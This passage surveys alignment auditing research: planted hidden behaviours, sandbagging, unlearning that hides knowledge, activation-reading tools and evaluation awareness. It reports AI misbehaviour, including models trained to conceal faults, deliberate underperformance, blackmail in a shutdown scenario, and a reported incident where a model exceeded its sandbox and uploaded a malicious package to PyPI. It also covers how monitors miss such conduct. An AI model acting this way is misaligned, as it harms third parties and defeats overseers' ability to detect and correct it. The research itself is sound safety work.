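Later experiments partly separate the two. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. In one example, the agent hypothesised from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it.

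*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave auditing agents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that text. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without access to that model's training data. This is better evidence that internal methods improve audits. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a fluent description can still be false, and the agent has to check it.

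Access to a model's internals may matter most when the model has a reason to perform badly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. They could not do so by questioning alone.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Auditing methods cannot be ranked from tests by a few teams on one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench*. Each was made from Llama 3.3 70B and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

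The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method, KTO, also penalised confessions.

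The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the test model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with helper | The test model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
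| User sampling, with helper | The test model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | The test model must continue an answer that starts with given words | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads conversations that another automated auditor held with the test model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

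The "helper" is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the first three tools did no better than chat alone. None of the three needs access to the model's internals.

The five internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the internal tools did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

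These rankings partly reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, probably because it prompts a model to produce more text like those documents. User sampling has a similar advantage. The test models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the models that praised only Anthropic researchers.

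Some internal tools found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. In one case, a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. In another case, the agent did use the evidence. It noticed a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. With either prefilling or text completion with a helper, it did so in 15.

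The internal tools therefore scored low partly because of the agent, and a more capable agent might use them better. Allowing ten guesses is also generous. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with any tool tested. The agent did not have the list, but it could still score by guessing common faults such as flattery. Scoring an agent that never contacts the test model would show how often such guesses succeed.

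### Comparing a model with its earlier version

None of the internal tools in *AuditBench* compared a test model with the original Llama. Such comparisons, known as model diffing, can greatly narrow the search. Anthropic likens them to the "diff" tools that let a programmer review the 50 changed lines of a program instead of all one million.

In a November 2026 study on using neurons for safety work, Shone and Dunlap applied this idea to individual neurons. They compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and interpreted the ones that had changed from the text that activates them and the words they promote. This works if fine-tuning mostly reuses neurons while keeping the functions they learned in pretraining, as Shone and Dunlap conclude it does. For example, a neuron that promoted food words before fine-tuning would still promote them afterwards, so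 its description would remain valid.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports a blind test with 68 LoRA adapters. Fifty-eight had a planted behaviour and ten were clean. Some adapters taught the model false facts. Others taught it to exploit loopholes in its reward, to assume the user's gender, or to give hints about a secret word while refusing to say the word or admit that a guess was correct. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

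| What the auditor could use | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Access to the model's internals nearly doubled the success rate, with more of the gain coming from steering (21 points) than from reading neurons (14 points). A simple comparison of the two models was therefore valuable even without explaining what individual neurons mean.

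The neuron readings were most useful when the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the model's answers could not reveal the behaviour. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

These results do not contradict *AuditBench*, because the Fellows' auditor was a much stronger model, could use the original network for comparison, and was tested on different behaviours. Running it on the *AuditBench* models would show which of these differences matters. The judge was also Claude Opus 5.5. It marked answers against a description of each adapter's training, but it might still be lenient towards the kind of vague answers it would give itself.

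### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It offers a similar test, because researchers know what the fine-tuning was supposed to remove. They usually check for knowledge of hacking with WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. If a model answers about 25% correctly, it is doing no better than guessing, and the knowledge seems to have been removed.

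Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that unlearned models gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Analysis of the neurons suggested that the methods hide it in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the internal computation, much like a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the usual check worked this way. Four other methods let the model reach the answer in its middle layers, then suppress it near the output by strengthening neurons that were already active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

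Interventions support this account. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back to first place, though the restored neurons might have brought back a little missing knowledge. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shift a model's activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Subtracting a single direction cannot supply the answers to so many different questions, so the model must still have contained them.

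The other nine models may not have lost any knowledge either, because a trigger that disrupts the whole computation could lower the scores on both kinds of test.

Experiments that treat the model as a black box also show that unlearned knowledge can be recovered. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to have lost, then tested them on other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, as 新智元 reports. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that models which passed standard tests could still reveal information when researchers changed the questions or prompted them strategically. The work on neurons adds an explanation of how the knowledge was hidden.

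### Does success with planted behaviour carry over?

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, while behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be spread more widely. This problem especially affects model diffing. An adapter that adds one behaviour leaves few other differences to sort through, whereas the full training of a chatbot changes its tone, knowledge and skills at once. Diffing would then be little help in isolating an unwanted behaviour, because no version of the chatbot exists that lacks only that behaviour.

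The tests may also be too hard in one respect, since the *AuditBench* models were specifically trained not to confess, whereas an accidental fault might be found just by asking the model. Nobody knows which kind of test model best resembles a future system that conceals its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend validating tools on many kinds, which seems right because tools that helped with one kind often did harm with another.

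Auditors in these exercises also have reason to expect a hidden behaviour. Every *AuditBench* model has one, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Such false alarms are a real risk, because models under honesty steering often claimed to be misaligned in ways they were not, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

How much false alarms matter depends on how common hidden behaviour is. Suppose an auditor finds 75% of planted behaviours and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In the Fellows' collection of 58 planted and ten clean adapters, about 98% of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 models of which only ten had hidden behaviour, it would flag seven or eight correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

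The success rates of 40%, 61% and 75% cover only the 58 adapters with planted behaviour. The ten clean adapters are too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. An auditor that wrongly flags 26% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten.

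## Auditing frontier models before release, and keeping pace with capabilities

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can check whether an auditor has found it. A new frontier model has no known answer to check against, but its developer must still decide whether to release it. Developers hope that looking inside a model will help them find aims that its behaviour conceals, tell whether it recognises that it is being tested, predict what it will do in new situations, and make targeted repairs when something is wrong.

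Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for this in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei wanted a kind of brain scan for models that would reliably find tendencies to deceive or seek power, and feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's stated goal was to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

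By late 2026, Anthropic routinely used interpretability in its audits but was still far from that goal. That summer it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

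### Turning activations into sentences

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) mentioned in the previous section each consist of two modified copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues record the residual stream at one token, in a middle or late layer. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this vector h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and returns a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

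‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to accurate reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. At first, the verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. But the summaries may have introduced a bias, because the researchers had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point.

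### What the sentences added to an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA text referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA text named the language well before the model used it.

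The model seemed overly focused on guessing the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. This is the audit's best result because the internal evidence led to a cause that the researchers could confirm independently and a developer can correct.

Another case looked like deception. The model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA text suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. References to deception appeared in the text only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph also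 showed that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's.

Researchers can also use NLA text in experiments. When a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the text had captured something the model used, because the edit did not mention the answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

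### Fluent but false

The descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. The two copies did not seem to be using a hidden code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

A more serious problem is that the verbalizer produces many false statements, and their frequency did not fall during training. For example, one output was right that a text was about Korean historical records but wrong that it named a particular source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

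These checks cover only claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can compare with the text itself. A claim that the model intends to mislead its grader can't be checked against that text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible motive that the activation does not encode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest using NLAs to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

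NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each activation requires about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. An auditor must choose which passages to examine and may miss the important one.

### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens gives less detail but does not require a second network. It estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how small changes to the residual stream at one layer affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. Averaging it over 1,000 texts gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens scores every token in the vocabulary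 by

W · norm(Jh)

where W is the model's own matrix for turning the final residual stream into token scores and norm is the usual rescaling.

Suppose that raising one coordinate of h by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The rates are 5 and 1, which average to 3. Ignoring the rescaling, a coordinate value of 2 then adds 6 to the lens's score for "spider". Averaging removes much of what is specific to each text and leaves the model's general tendency to output the word.

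The main finding is that the model also uses these directions in its reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

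To test whether these directions matter more than others, Gurnee and colleagues located each intermediate concept by a separate method and split its representation into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from affecting the word directions in later layers.

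The finding also suggested a way to change behaviour. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing the related word directions largely reversed the improvement.

But much of what a model does bypasses these directions. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made the model name French as the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass the directions, in which case the lens would not show it.

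### When a model suspects a test

Audits depend on a model behaving as it would in ordinary use. This has become harder to assume as models have become better at recognising tests. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

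At that rate, only about 20 of 500 test runs would be free of suspicion. If the model had a 10% chance of misbehaving in each of those 20 runs and never misbehaved in the others, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, so reading its output is not enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and looked for signs that it believed it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the study, gives a rate of 26% for one set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

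Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its belief. Adding an activation direction associated with being tested raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations. More realistic wording lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. The measure therefore tracks something relevant, but its absolute values are unreliable. In one test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed awareness.

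In that test, an AI assistant discovers that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on Sonnet 4.5 and found "fake" and "fictional" among the lens's top words before the model wrote anything. They then removed the directions for 28 such tokens.

| | Unmodified model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
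| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The first change is not very surprising, since these directions make the model more likely to say words such as "fake". The second matters more because it suggests that recognising the test had suppressed some blackmail. Even so, the modified model declined to blackmail in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

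In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools now reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a developer can only correct for the effect if it knows its direction and size.

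The same uncertainty affects claims that newer models are safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes nine of 43 cybersecurity test runs at the institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Later models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. Repeating the tests with the signs of awareness removed would help separate the two explanations.

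### An incident that the audits did not predict

Anthropic's September assessment shows how much internal evidence contributes when a model has already done harm. In one cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout the exercise, the model generally described the internet as simulated in its written reasoning.

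To find out whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas during the exercise the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this in writing but did not significantly change its actions. It abandoned the upload to the real PyPI only when told unambiguously that the computers it was using were live.

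The model's activations gave much weaker evidence of its biased reasoning than the experiments on its behaviour did. NLAs and a second tool, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word, weakly suggested that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

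The pre-release audit had found some evidence of the tendency. In its summary of that audit, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for its users and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware it was transgressing. But the audit did not predict how far this tendency would go in an unfamiliar situation.

### Can interpretability keep pace?

In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices used to oversee frontier systems. Researchers disagree on what interpretability can do about this.

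The most ambitious approach is full reverse engineering. A complete account of a network could show that it has no hidden aim, whereas a partial account could always miss one. The network that adds on a clock face shows that a detailed account is possible for a small network, and compact proofs show how such an account can support a guarantee. But the decomposition of a language model with 67 million parameters failed when an optimiser chose harmful combinations of its supposedly unimportant parts to remove, and frontier models are far larger.

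Frontier models also change quickly. Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 12 November cheema was criticising the one on Mythos 5.2. A complete account that took a year to produce would describe an outdated model. Some of the work may carry over, since fine-tuning seems to reuse most neurons for their old functions and NLAs seem to work on related versions of a model, but nobody has shown that enough carries over to make a complete account practical.

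In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse engineering and towards specific safety problems, with measurable tasks and a preference for the simplest method that works. The team's own results support this choice, because simple probes had detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders. The blackmail experiment is also consistent with this approach, as it required only a list of words and their directions.

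With this approach, researchers can measure progress only on problems they have thought of. Before the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, which helps with similar failures but not with entirely new kinds.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to rule out deception. Current tools leave much of a model unexplained, and failing to find deception does not prove there is none. Nanda still values interpretability as an extra layer of defence. If one method misses 30% of deceptive models, another misses 40%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss 12%.

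If the failures are not independent, the two could together miss as many as 30%. The Mythos 5 incident shows how failures can coincide. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the incident because the model's claim that everything was simulated misled them too. Other safeguards designed to block dangerous actions would have stopped it. This supports using several layers, which should rely on different evidence. NLAs and the Jacobian lens may be less independent than they seem, since both depend on what a model can put into words.

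Another hope is that AI agents will do most of the analysis, so that the analysis improves as models do. Agents already work at a scale that people cannot match. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

However, an earlier agentic search had missed one of the four incidents, and the auditing agents described in the previous section often failed to use the evidence their tools provided. A developer that suspects its models of hiding their aims also has reason to doubt an audit by a closely related model. People can limit this risk by asking agents for specific predictions and testing them by experiment, but they cannot repeat the agents' work on millions of transcripts.

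Even a trustworthy analyst might struggle if models rely on concepts that people lack. NLAs and the Jacobian lens would be particularly affected, because both express their results in human language, and the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger a model cannot describe, although methods that examine the model's mechanisms can detect it.

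The best evidence against this worry is that the word directions accounted for most of the causal effect in two-step reasoning. If deception requires the same kind of flexible reasoning, much of it may be expressible in words. But those experiments used concepts that already have names, such as animals and countries, so they could not show how often a model reasons with unnamed ones. A more direct test would be to train a model to depend on a useful category that has no name, then check whether either tool reveals it.
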